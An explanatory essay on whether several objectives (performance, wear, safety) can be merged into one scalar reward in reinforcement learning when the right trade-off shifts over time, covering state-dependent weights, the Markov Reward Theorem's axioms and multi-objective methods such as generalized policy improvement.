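# Collapsing several goals into one scalar reward when the right trade-off changes over time

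## Rewards, weights and the three meanings of "one number"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, which measures progress towards a goal. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In a board game, the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. Most tasks outside games have no such obvious score. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a wind turbine, which should produce as much power as possible, although high output strains its components and shortens their life. Anyone who trains an agent to run the turbine must turn both goals, high output and long component life, into a reward.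 The usual method is to add them up, and the dispute is over whether one sum is enough when the right balance between the goals changes during the task.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a wheeled robot delivers parcels around a hospital, one after another, throughout a shift. Its owner wants it to make deliveries (performance), avoid wear (longevity) and avoid collisions (safety).

The *state* is the information the robot acts on: its position, any parcel on board, its battery charge and the people in the corridor. An *action* is anything it can do at that moment, such as driving fast, driving slowly, waiting or taking the long way round. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training consists of changing this rule.

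The *return* is the total of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counted for less. The *discount factor*, written γ and usually between 0 and 1, reduces a later reward by multiplying it once for every step it lies in the future.

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent earns more by finishing sooner. The same factor sets a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps here. If the robot takes one step per second, that is less than two minutes, and a bearing that will fail next month counts for practically nothing. The designer therefore does better to penalize wear as it happens than to penalize only the breakdown.

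### What a weight is

At each step the designer can write down three numbers. R₁ is 1 when the robot hands over a parcel and 0 otherwise. R₂ is minus the wear that the step causes, in whatever unit the mechanics use. R₃ is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Such a list, with one number for each objective, is a *vector reward*. A *scalar reward* is a single number, and the commonest way from the list to the single number is a *weighted sum*:

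R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃

A weight is an exchange rate between objectives, fixed before the agent acts. Hayes and colleagues define it as the amount that one unit of an objective contributes to the total. With weights of 1 for deliveries, 0.5 for wear and 20 for collisions, a unit of wear cancels out half a delivery and a collision cancels out twenty deliveries. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying all three by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank.

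Designers mostly find their weights by trial and error. They assign rewards and penalties, train the agent, watch what it does, and adjust the numbers if they dislike the result. Hayes and colleagues describe this as a "semi-blind manual process". One reason is that a weight sets how much each unit of a goal counts toward the reward, but not how much of that goal the agent will achieve, so doubling the weight on power output may not double the power.

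Suppose training could produce three policies for the robot, with the following averages per shift. The last two columns give the undiscounted return under two different sets of weights.

| Policy | Deliveries | Wear | Collisions | Weights 1, 0.5, 20 | Weights 1, 0.2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 31.5 |
| Gentle | 30 | 10 | 0.1 | 23 | 27.5 |
| Jerky | 30 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 23.5 |

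Whether Fast or Gentle scores higher depends on the weights. Jerky scores lower than Gentle under any positive weights, because Gentle makes just as many deliveries with less wear and fewer collisions. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Of these three, Fast and Gentle are Pareto-optimal.

Choosing between them requires a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a value to each combination of results. The weighted sum is the simplest such rule. An owner who finds more than one collision in five shifts unacceptable, however many parcels arrive, has a utility function that is not a weighted sum.

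### The frozen exchange rate

The trio of performance, longevity and safety comes from work on teams of exploring rovers. Klinkhammer, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Learning in Complex Domains*, wrote that many real problems require an agent to balance the three "across different timelines", and that the key is to let agents determine "what matters when". They object that a weighted sum "freezes" the trade-off, so the exchange rate stays the same regardless of supply and demand. For the delivery robot, the penalty for a collision always equals the reward for twenty deliveries, whatever the time of day and however many parcels are in the queue.

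Behaviour can change a good deal while the weights stay fixed, so the objection is easy to overstate. Suppose that driving fast down a corridor saves time worth 0.05 of a delivery, and that a collision counts as a loss of 20 deliveries. In an empty corridor, the extra speed adds one chance in a thousand of a collision, an expected loss of 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 deliveries, so the robot drives fast. When visitors are about, speed adds one chance in a hundred, the expected loss rises to 0.2, and the robot slows down under the same weights.

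A fixed weighting keeps the relative importance of wear the same, but sometimes it should change. The owner has little reason to spare the bearings the day before the robot is scrapped, whereas wear matters more than usual if every other robot is in the workshop and this is the only one in service.

### Three complaints

People who object to "one number" may be objecting to constant weights, to a reward that lacks the information the trade-off depends on, or to combining the objectives at all. These objections are often raised together, but each needs a different fix.

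Constant weights are the easiest to mend. Let each weight depend on the state s:

R(s, a) = w₁(s)R₁(s, a) + w₂(s)R₂(s, a) + w₃(s)R₃(s, a)

Everything on the right depends only on the present state and the action a, so R does too. R is therefore still a single number and still a *Markov reward*, meaning that it doesn't depend on anything that happened earlier. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a Markov reward as one that the agent receives or can compute from its most immediate experience. An objection to constant weights is therefore not an argument against merging the objectives.

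Klinkhammer and colleagues nearly concede this. They open with problems whose reward "cannot be collapsed into a single number". But their own method follows, at each moment, whichever partial reward best agrees with the overall task, and they describe it as a linear combination of those rewards whose parameters keep adapting to the state of the world. By that description, they object to keeping the weights constant.

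A recent robot shows the repair at work. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation*, trained a two-wheeled machine that must stay upright and find its way around obstacles, using the same two wheels for both jobs. Their reward is

r = β(s)·r_bal + (1 − β(s))·r_nav + r_safe

where r_bal rewards balance, r_nav rewards progress towards the goal, and r_safe penalises excessive speed and risky acceleration. The weight β grows with the robot's tilt: it is 0 when the robot stands upright, one half at 45 degrees and 1 when it lies flat. In simulation, no fixed weight that they tried achieved both goals, and the robot either stood until time ran out or fell over. With the moving weight it reached its goal in 98% of trials on a fixed map and 95% on the hardest random maps. That does not rule out a fixed weight they did not try,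 but it does show that a trade-off which changes from moment to moment can live inside a scalar reward.

With constant weights, the return is w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + w₃G₃, where each G is the total for one objective, so the table above needs only totals. Once the repair makes the weights vary, the return also depends on the state in which each delivery and each scratch occurred. The robot's actions affect its state, so they also affect the weights. If a low battery raised the value of a delivery, the robot might gain by running its battery down.

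The formula works only if s contains everything the weights depend on. The complaint about missing information concerns cases where it doesn't. For example, if wear should count for less as the scrapping date approaches, but the state doesn't include the date, no function w₂(s) can express the change. The remedy is *state augmentation*, adding a record such as a clock or a running total to the state. With s⁺ = (s, date), the weight w₂(s⁺) is again an ordinary state-dependent weight.

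The gap can also lie in what the agent observes. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example with two places, A and B. In A the agent can stay, for no reward, or jump to B for a reward of 1. B is a trap, where it loses 1 at every step until the run ends. If the run lasts ten steps, the best plan is to stay for nine and jump on the tenth, for a return of 1. Without a clock, the agent can't tell one moment in A from another, and its best plan is never to jump. Adding the time left to its input solves the problem without changing the rewards. Pardo and colleagues saw the same change in a simulated hopping robot. Given the clock, it learned to throw itself forward as time ran out, because falling after the deadline didn't lower its return. They call this a "photo finish". The delivery robot is in much the same position on its last Thursday.

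Sometimes the missing information is about the past. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which the first step yields a vector reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chance, and at the second step the agent chooses between the same two rewards. Utility is the smaller of the two totals, as it might be for someone who wants to treat two people fairly. An agent that remembers the first reward picks the other one and always ends with (4, 4), a utility of 4. An agent that knows only its present state picks the same reward again half the time, so its utility averages 2.

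Vamplew and Foale warn that if the policy depends on the rewards so far, the system must keep measuring those rewards after training, and the instruments used in the laboratory may not be available in the field. The balancing robot avoids this problem because its reward weight depends on tilt, which an on-board sensor already measures. How difficult it is to augment the state therefore depends on what has to be added. Augmentation may also be unavoidable, because *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some combinations of task and environment, no Markov reward expresses the task.

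A state may also lack the owner's current opinion of the trade-off. Hayes and colleagues note that people change their minds about trade-offs while the task stays the same, and that an agent with a single objective then needs retraining or updating. Methods with "dynamic weights", which *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) summarises, give the policy the current weights as an extra input, so that one policy can serve many trade-offs. This is in effect state augmentation, with the weights as the added record. But the designer needs the separate rewards to train such a policy, because they must be added up again under each new set of weights.

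The complaint about merging still applies after both repairs. Under the weights 1, 0.5 and 20, a step with one unit of wear and no delivery earns −0.5. A step with a delivery and three units of wear earns 1 − 1.5, which is also −0.5. An agent that receives only the sum cannot tell from it which of the two happened. Weights that change over time do not help, because the terms are still added together. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, add that some utility functions have no scalar equivalent, such as a strict order of priority in which no amount of the lesser good makes up for a loss of the greater.

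However, keeping the objectives separate does not by itself let the trade-off change. With any constant set of weights, a problem with a vector reward reduces to an ordinary one whose reward is the weighted sum, as described in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023). A designer can also combine objectives at one level and keep them separate at another. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026), the agent keeps separate value estimates for its lower-level objectives and weighs them when it acts, using weights that a learned function computes from the state. That function is trained with a scalar reward for long-term survival.

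### Four positions

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that a scalar reward suffices, and they list "different trade-offs over time" among the things it can represent. Vamplew and colleagues want the agent to receive the objectives as a vector, partly because needs such as relief from pain and from hunger operate on quite different time scales. A third group would exclude some goals from the trade-offs, making safety a limit that no number of deliveries can outweigh, or a priority that comes before everything else. Klinkhammer and colleagues train a separate policy on each *sub-reward*, a reward for one part of the task, and have the agent switch between these policies as its situation changes.

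## The case that one reward is enough

People who defend a single reward accept that an owner may want several things. They argue that anyone who knows what they want, including how much of one good they would give up for another, can express it as one number per step. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed this in 2004 as the *reward hypothesis*: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a scalar signal that the agent receives. Reward in this sense is not pleasure. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's account of a 2023 discussion with Sutton, gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training for a later goal.

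In 2021 Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, proposed the *reward-is-enough hypothesis*, which holds that abilities such as perception, memory and language arise when an agent maximizes a reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger must still recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff its rivals. Silver and colleagues warn against confusing this with the reward hypothesis, which is about the goals a reward can express rather than the abilities an agent gains by pursuing one. A dispute over performance, longevity and safety depends mainly on the reward hypothesis. On that question, they hold that a scalar can represent both weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. A person can also supply the reward by watching the agent, so a reward can express even an "I'll know it when I see it" goal.

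"Reward is enough" draws its best evidence about balancing goals from AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero was rewarded only for the final result, and it learned to balance attack against defence and to play safe when ahead. The right trade-off between risk and safety changes with the state of the game, and AlphaZero learned to adjust it from a fixed reward.

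This works because attack and defence are both means to winning, so the chance of winning determines how to trade one off against the other in every position. The hospital robot is a harder case. If its owner values deliveries, undamaged bearings and visitors' safety each for its own sake, no further goal determines the trade-offs, so the argument for a single reward has to rest on the owner's preferences.

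### From preferences to a number

Bowling and colleagues asked exactly which preferences a reward can express. One of their examples is a driverless taxi that runs between an airport and a university and should balance safety, timeliness and energy use.

The argument starts from *histories*. A history is the whole sequence of what the agent observes and does. For the taxi, it might be one complete journey. Because traffic is unpredictable, a way of driving leads to a range of possible histories, each with some probability. Decision theorists call such a range a *lottery*. The designer's goal is a preference relation over lotteries. A ≿ B means the designer likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B means the designer is indifferent. The designer can hold these preferences before knowing anything about the environment, including how the roads work. One policy is at least as good as another if,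 from some point onwards, the designer always likes the histories it produces at least as much.

The first four axioms come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. An example involves three journeys: one arrives on time, one arrives ten minutes late, and one ends in a crash.

- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. Offered a prompt journey that uses a lot of energy and a late one that uses little, the designer prefers one or is indifferent, and may not answer "I can't compare them".
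- *Transitivity*: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. A designer who prefers prompt to late and late to a crash also prefers prompt to a crash.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. If prompt beats late, it still does when both plans carry the same one-in-ten chance of a closed road and the same detour.
- *Continuity*: if A ≿ B ≿ C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. There is some chance of a crash, perhaps a minute one, that the designer would accept in order to avoid a certain delay.

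Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to every history, such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher average u. We can find these numbers from the break-even gambles. For example, u can be set at 1 for the prompt journey and 0 for the crash. If the designer is indifferent between a certain delay and a gamble with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash and a prompt arrival otherwise, the late journey has a utility of 0.9999. The delay lowers utility by 0.0001 and the crash lowers it by 1, so one crash is as bad as 10,000 delays. Asking similar questions about energy puts it on the same scale.

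A defender of the reward hypothesis would say that a single number can still represent the taxi's trade-offs, because the exchange rate between the taxi's goals records choices the designer would make anyway.

Four axioms are already enough for one number per step. Write h for the history so far and h·t for the same history followed by a new step t. The designer can reward each step by the amount it raises utility:

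r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole journey, if the empty history has utility 0. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, so computing it could require remembering the entire history. A Markov reward, which depends only on the present step, requires one more axiom.

### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues call the fifth axiom *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a single step, meaning one observation and the action that follows it, and let t·A be the lottery in which t happens first and A follows. The axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each step, such that for all lotteries A and B

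1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B  ~  1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

Each side is a gamble between two lotteries, with the fractions as probabilities. The condition is easier to read in terms of utility:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step before two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it cannot reverse a preference or create one. Suppose γ(t) = 1, t is a five-minute charging stop, A is a prompt journey and B is a late one. One fair coin yields either "stop, then A" or B, and another yields either "stop, then B" or A. Both coins give the same chances of a stop, of A and of B, and the designer doesn't mind which journey the stop delays.

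The reward follows in two lines. Let the history h take the place of A, and let the empty history, with utility 0, take the place of B. Then write r(t) for the utility of the step t on its own:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

According to the *Markov Reward Theorem*, preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there exist a reward r and a discount γ, each depending only on the present step, for which this equation holds and ranking by average u always matches the designer's preferences. Bowling and colleagues have also formalized the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

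The equation computes the usual return one step at a time, except that the discount factor γ may vary from step to step. If γ is always 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Setting γ to 0 at the end of a run excludes all later rewards. The preferences determine γ, so the designer doesn't choose it for convenience. The preferences also determine r, apart from its overall scale.

Vamplew and Foale's fairness example, in which utility is the smaller of two people's totals, satisfies the first four axioms but breaks the fifth. On their own, rewards of (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally good because the smaller total is 0 in both cases. After a first step worth (4, 0), however, a reward of (0, 4) raises utility to 4, while another (4, 0) leaves it at 0. The fifth axiom fails because no γ can scale the original difference of 0 to the new difference of 4.

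### What "if and only if" demands

Given the theorem, a critic who says one reward is not enough has to name the axiom that the goal breaks. The robot's having three goals, or their importance shifting during the day, is not enough, because r(t) can be any function of the present step. Bowling and colleagues accept that vector rewards can express more goals than scalar ones, but every extra goal violates at least one axiom. A strict order of priority violates continuity, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for such cases. A limit on an average can break independence, and objectives with different discount factors generally break temporal γ-indifference.

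Anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five axioms, so defenders of a single scalar reward cannot claim that it expresses every goal unchanged. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that designers should ask each time whether accepting the axioms is appropriate. David Abel is also one of the four people who proved the theorem.

The result also depends on how Bowling and colleagues translate "goals" and "well thought of" into mathematics. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the link between preferring a policy and preferring its outcomes as a natural choice, but one of several. The older proof that no Markov reward can express certain tasks shows why this choice matters. That proof uses two kinds of counterexample, and Bowling and colleagues answer each differently.

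In one example, the owner accepts a policy only if it would take the right action in a room that the policy never leads the agent to enter. Two policies that differ only in that room produce identical histories. Anyone whose preferences are about what happens has no reason to favour either, so this goal falls outside the theorem's assumptions. In the other example, the owner wants the agent to act differently in two rooms but doesn't care which action it takes in which room. The right action in one room then depends on the action in the other, which violates the fifth axiom.

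Even some researchers who want to move past the hypothesis accept the theorem with these qualifications. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the reward hypothesis as "axiomatically settled" and directs its challenge at the open-ended process of evolution instead.

### The cost of breaking an axiom

None of this proves that a good goal must satisfy the axioms. Defenders support that claim by pointing out that an agent has to act. At a junction, the taxi must turn left, turn right or wait, and waiting also has consequences. It needs some rule for choosing, and its choices over many junctions amount to ranking some histories above others. If that ranking breaks an axiom, the designer may come to regret what the taxi does.

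The harm is easiest to see when preferences violate transitivity. Suppose a taxi ranks the quiet route above the fast one, the fast one above the cheap one, and the cheap one above the quiet one. If it is willing to spend a little energy each time it switches to a route it ranks higher, it can switch three times and end up on its original route with less charge in the battery.

Bowling and colleagues defend independence by appealing to a weaker principle that follows from it, *sequential consistency*. Under this principle, the best way to continue after an event should be the same whether the event is only a possibility or has already happened. People often violate this. Someone may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, yet take the $100 when the hundredth day arrives. A taxi with such preferences could leave the depot with a plan for what to do if a bridge is closed, find the bridge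 closed, and abandon the plan even though the plan allowed for everything it had learned. Bowling and colleagues think a person might reject independence but would find it much harder to reject sequential consistency.

These arguments support some axioms better than others. The three-route cycle does no harm to a taxi that never encounters it. A designer can even break continuity without being inconsistent, by always refusing to trade crashes against delays. But punctuality would then almost never affect the taxi's choices, because nearly every choice of route or speed changes the risk of a crash slightly, and any difference in that risk would outweigh any delay.

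### When only the fifth axiom fails

A designer whose preferences violate only temporal γ-indifference still ranks histories coherently, but the present step doesn't contain enough information. Bowling and colleagues supply it by letting the reward depend on what the designer observes (*objective goals*) rather than on what the agent observes (*subjective goals*). The designer may observe more. For example, a taxi company may know whether the passenger caught the flight when the taxi does not. The theorem then applies to the designer's steps, which can include a record of the past, such as a counter or a list of completed subtasks.

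In the fairness example, the record is the pair of running totals, and the reward is the increase in the smaller total. After a first step of (4, 0), choosing (0, 4) raises the smaller total from 0 to 4 and gives a reward of 4, while choosing (4, 0) again gives a reward of 0. This reward is Markov because the state includes the totals.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a "stock" to the state, in effect a running account of reward. According to Abel and Ho, this allows goals such as keeping a return within a chosen range. The owner of the hospital robot might use it to keep a month's wear between two limits.

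Bowling and colleagues apply the same remedy to an example of risk aversion, though it achieves less there than it first appears to. The agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. The goal is a high average total with a penalty for variance. If the penalty is heavy enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the random result, so that the total is always 1. Once the state includes the random result, a Markov reward can produce this policy.

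A reward can yield the right behaviour in one environment without expressing the designer's goal in every environment. Suppose the designer scores each option by its average total minus four times the variance. A certain total of 1 scores 1 and a certain total of 0 scores 0, so the certain 1 is better. Now replace each option with a coin flip between that option and a total of 0. The first becomes an even gamble between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.5. The second is still a certain 0, which scores 0 and is now better. This reversal violates the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options equally with the same third option shouldn't change which one is preferred. Adding a record to the state can't fix the violation.

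### Goals that resist ranking

Completeness faces a different objection, that it demands too much of the person who holds the preferences. Robert Aumann made this criticism in 1962, and Abel and colleagues apply it to the reward hypothesis. They doubt that happiness and justice are always comparable, or that a walk on the beach and a breakfast can be measured on one scale. If they are right, a reward can encode only goals that don't involve such comparisons.

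The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls concrete options *incomparable* when no positive comparison between them is true, meaning neither is better and they are not equally good. *Incommensurable* describes a relation between abstract values, such as justice and mercy. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that incommensurable things "lack a common measure".

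A defender of a single reward can't easily treat every hard case as a tie, even though completeness allows indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Joseph Raz. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. No utility function can reproduce this pattern, because if the legal and musical careers have the same u, and the improved legal career has a higher u than the original, it also has a higher u than the musical one. The taxi's designer could be in the same position, unable to rank a journey with one hard stop against one that is ten minutes late, and still unable to when the delay is nine minutes.

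One reply is that the theorem requires the designer to say only which of two histories is better, not what safety is worth in general. Abel and colleagues themselves quote Chang's remark that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length. A specific task may supply that respect. A hospital that can't rank care against thrift in the abstract may still have a clear view about which of two delivery robot shifts was better.

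If the designer still has no view, the defender can again point out that the taxi has to do something. Silver and colleagues note that a designer can, in principle, encode any behaviour by choosing a reward that induces it. Leaving gaps in a ranking is also risky. Someone with Raz's preferences might give up the improved legal career for music, and then music for the ordinary legal career. They would end up with something worse than they started with, even though neither exchange was for the worse.

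A careful agent can avoid that loss by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse, so the risk doesn't show that gaps are irrational. A clear purpose doesn't always close them either. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal, which she calls being "on a par".

The defender's replies make it plausible that some reward will get acceptable behaviour out of the taxi, but they don't show that the reward expresses what the designer meant, because specifying it means settling questions the designer had left open. Sutton's hypothesis was about everything we mean by goals, and on that Abel and colleagues have the stronger argument. This can matter in practice too, because the agent will follow a ratio between hard stops and delays exactly, even if the designer had no real view and entered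 it just to fill the space.

### A reward that exists but is hard to write

When a designer's preferences satisfy all five axioms, the theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists, and Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm for finding it. The algorithm sorts the possible outcomes by preference, searches for the break-even gambles and calculates r and γ from those gambles. It handles every combination of observation and action separately, and has to sort about twice as many outcomes as combinations. If the hospital robot had twenty yes-or-no sensor readings and five actions, there would be about five million combinations, and the algorithm would have to sort about ten million outcomes.

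The answers would also have to be consistent, even about crashes with a probability of one in 10,000. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's choices often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from behaving rationally in pursuit of it. This answers the objection to the theorem, but in practice a designer still has only the preferences that people report.

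Silver and colleagues suggest that intelligence may emerge under many different rewards. In their example, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even build a pebble-collecting corporation. This doesn't help a designer choose a reward, because an owner who wanted parcels delivered would still have an agent that pursued pebbles.

Silver and Sutton, two of the same group, later addressed this difficulty in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They wrote that pursuing a single reward signal does not, on the surface, seem to suit a general-purpose AI that users can steer. They proposed keeping the scalar but having a neural network compute it from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The network would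 then be retrained on the user's reports of satisfaction, so the combination could change over time. The agent would still maximize one number, but the designer would no longer have to know the right weighting in advance. The network would need the separate measurements as inputs, and it could correct a bad trade-off only after the user had noticed and reported it.

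## The case for keeping the objectives separate

In Silver and Sutton's fitness example, a network turns heart rate, sleep and steps into one number before the agent learns anything from them. Vamplew and colleagues would give the agent the separate numbers and let it combine them when it acts. Vamplew and two of these colleagues, Foale and Dazeley, recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that they gave a talk on the subject in 2015, after which Sutton remarked that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

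Both sides usually reduce the objectives to one number so that the agent can rank its options, but they disagree about when to do it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer combines the objectives into a single reward before the agent learns. In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the agent receives a vector reward and a utility function. It learns how much of each objective to expect from each action, then applies the utility function to those expectations when it chooses.

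### Changing the weights after training

An agent trained on a weighted sum of objectives learns only about the one set of weights in that sum. Vamplew and his co-authors imagine a driverless car whose designers have carefully balanced travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use in its reward. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the designers must change the reward and retrain the car. A car that had learned about the four objectives separately could put more weight on fuel and change how it drives immediately.

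This works because of a simple property of averages. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total of objective i that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then carries on with its usual policy. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the value of the action under any weights is

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + w₃Q₃(s, a)

The agent learns the three Qs from experience, and the weights play no part in them.

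Suppose the delivery robot is at a junction where it can take the crowded main corridor or the quieter service corridor. It has learned what to expect from each over the rest of the shift. A delivery has a weight of 1 and a collision has a weight of 20. The last two columns show the value of each action before and after the owner decides to scrap the robot and sets the weight on wear to 0.

| Action | Deliveries | Wear | Collisions | Value, wear weight 0.5 | Value, wear weight 0 |
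|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 6 | −4 | −0.05 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Service corridor | 5 | −2 | −0.01 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

The robot takes the service corridor on an ordinary day and the main corridor on its last day. Its choice changes when the weight on wear falls below 0.1, without any new learning. If it had trained on the weighted sum, it would have only the totals 3.0 and 3.8, and it couldn't calculate from them what the new totals would be if wear stopped mattering.

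Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent that has learned a model of its surroundings, such as how long each corridor takes to cross, can keep that model when the reward changes. They argue that it would still need many observations of the new reward and would perform poorly until it had them. But a designer who knows the new reward formula could give it to the agent, which could then make a new plan without further experience. The argument about retraining therefore applies most strongly to agents that learn values directly, without such a model.

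An agent can re-weight only the things it has measured. The twelve authors suggest that an agent could also learn about factors that don't yet matter to its owner. For example, the hospital robot might record its noise in case the hospital later sends it out at night.

### Learning a set of policies

The values in the table are for a robot that follows its usual policy after the junction, and that policy may be a poor one under the new weights. For example, Gentle scores higher than Fast under the ordinary weights, so the robot learns Gentle. When the weight on wear drops to 0, Gentle scores 28 and Fast scores 30.

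A robot that has stored values only for Gentle can calculate the 28 correctly, but it has never learned what Fast would achieve. It may improve on Gentle a little by choosing the action with the highest re-weighted value at each junction. But each of those values is calculated as if the robot will drive gently from then on.

The remedy is to learn several policies and store separate values for each. Write Qᵢᵏ for the value of objective i under stored policy k. When new weights arrive, the agent scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score:

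π(s) = argmaxₐ maxₖ [w₁Q₁ᵏ(s, a) + w₂Q₂ᵏ(s, a) + w₃Q₃ᵏ(s, a)]

*Generalized policy improvement* combines stored policies into a new one when the weights on the objectives change. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the combined policy does at least as well under the new weights as any of the stored policies. This guarantee is weak if all the stored policies do badly under those weights.

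Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) proved a stronger guarantee in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*: an agent whose stored policies include a *convex coverage set* can behave optimally under any new weights with no extra training. Such a set contains, for every possible set of weights, at least one policy that is optimal under those weights. If Fast, Gentle and Jerky were the only policies available to the robot, Fast and Gentle would form a convex coverage set, because Jerky never scores higher than Gentle. The paper's algorithm builds the set by repeatedly choosing a weighting and training a policy for it. If the algorithm stops early, there is still a known limit on how far the agent will fall short of the optimum.

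The agent trains more in advance so that it can respond quickly later, which is worthwhile only if the weights are likely to change. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) reduces this advance training by using the option keyboard, a more powerful way of combining policies. This method needs significantly fewer stored policies for the same guarantee and can also solve some tasks whose utility is not a weighted sum.

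The guarantee holds only if the weights change and the environment stays the same. If the hospital closes a corridor, the stored totals are wrong no matter what the weights are. The calculation also treats the new weights as permanent, so an agent that expects them to change again before the shift ends may need a different plan.

### Preferences that are not weighted sums

The owner of a delivery robot may want as many deliveries as possible, as long as the robot ends its shift with at least a fifth of its battery charge. No fixed weighting of deliveries against charge can express this preference, because extra charge matters a great deal below the threshold and not at all above it. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent with a vector reward can optimize any such utility function directly, whereas a weighted sum limits the solutions it can find.

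A defender of scalar rewards can replace the weighted sum with a more complicated formula. But the battery may pass the threshold at noon and fall below it by evening, so nobody can compute the final utility until the shift ends. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that something outside the agent must keep the totals, and that the agent will receive a reward of zero at every step but the last, which slows learning. In an unpredictable environment, the agent also needs the running totals in its state, as in Vamplew and Foale's fairness example.

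The point about slow learning is too strong, because the designer can use Bowling and colleagues' method and reward each step by the amount it raises utility. The running totals are harder to avoid. If the agent has to see the total for every objective, it already has most of the information a vector reward would provide, so there is little reason to make it learn from the scalar alone.

The three also point out that "maximize utility on average" is ambiguous when utility is not a weighted sum. Suppose a robot serves two wards, utility is the smaller of their two delivery totals, and a daily coin flip sends four parcels to one ward and none to the other. The smaller total is 0 every day, so average utility is 0. Yet each ward averages two parcels a day, and the utility of those averages is 2. The first figure is the *expected scalarized return* and the second is the *scalarized expected return*.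 An agent that receives only the utility as its reward can pursue only the first, while one that receives both totals as a vector can pursue either.

However, an owner who prefers the second figure is indifferent between sending all the parcels to one ward and sending them all to the other, but prefers a coin flip between the two wards to either option. That preference violates the independence axiom, so this benefit of vectors appeals only to people willing to drop the axiom.

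### Values that people can inspect

Separate values also make a choice easier to explain. If a robot with the values in the table were asked why it took the service corridor, it could report that the detour would mean one fewer delivery, reduce wear by two units and cut the expected number of collisions from 0.05 to 0.01. A robot trained on the weighted sum could report only that 3.8 is more than 3.0. If the owner thinks the robot is too cautious, the separate values help show whether it overestimates the danger or gives collisions too much weight.

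*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, describes agents that combine several values with a non-linear function. A commenter on the essay asked whether this was just "single-objective RL with a more complicated objective", since anyone could call the combined function the objective. The same commenter said that keeping the values separate in a vector has two advantages that no single objective can provide, however complicated it is. A person can inspect the vector, and can change how the agent combines its entries while it is running.

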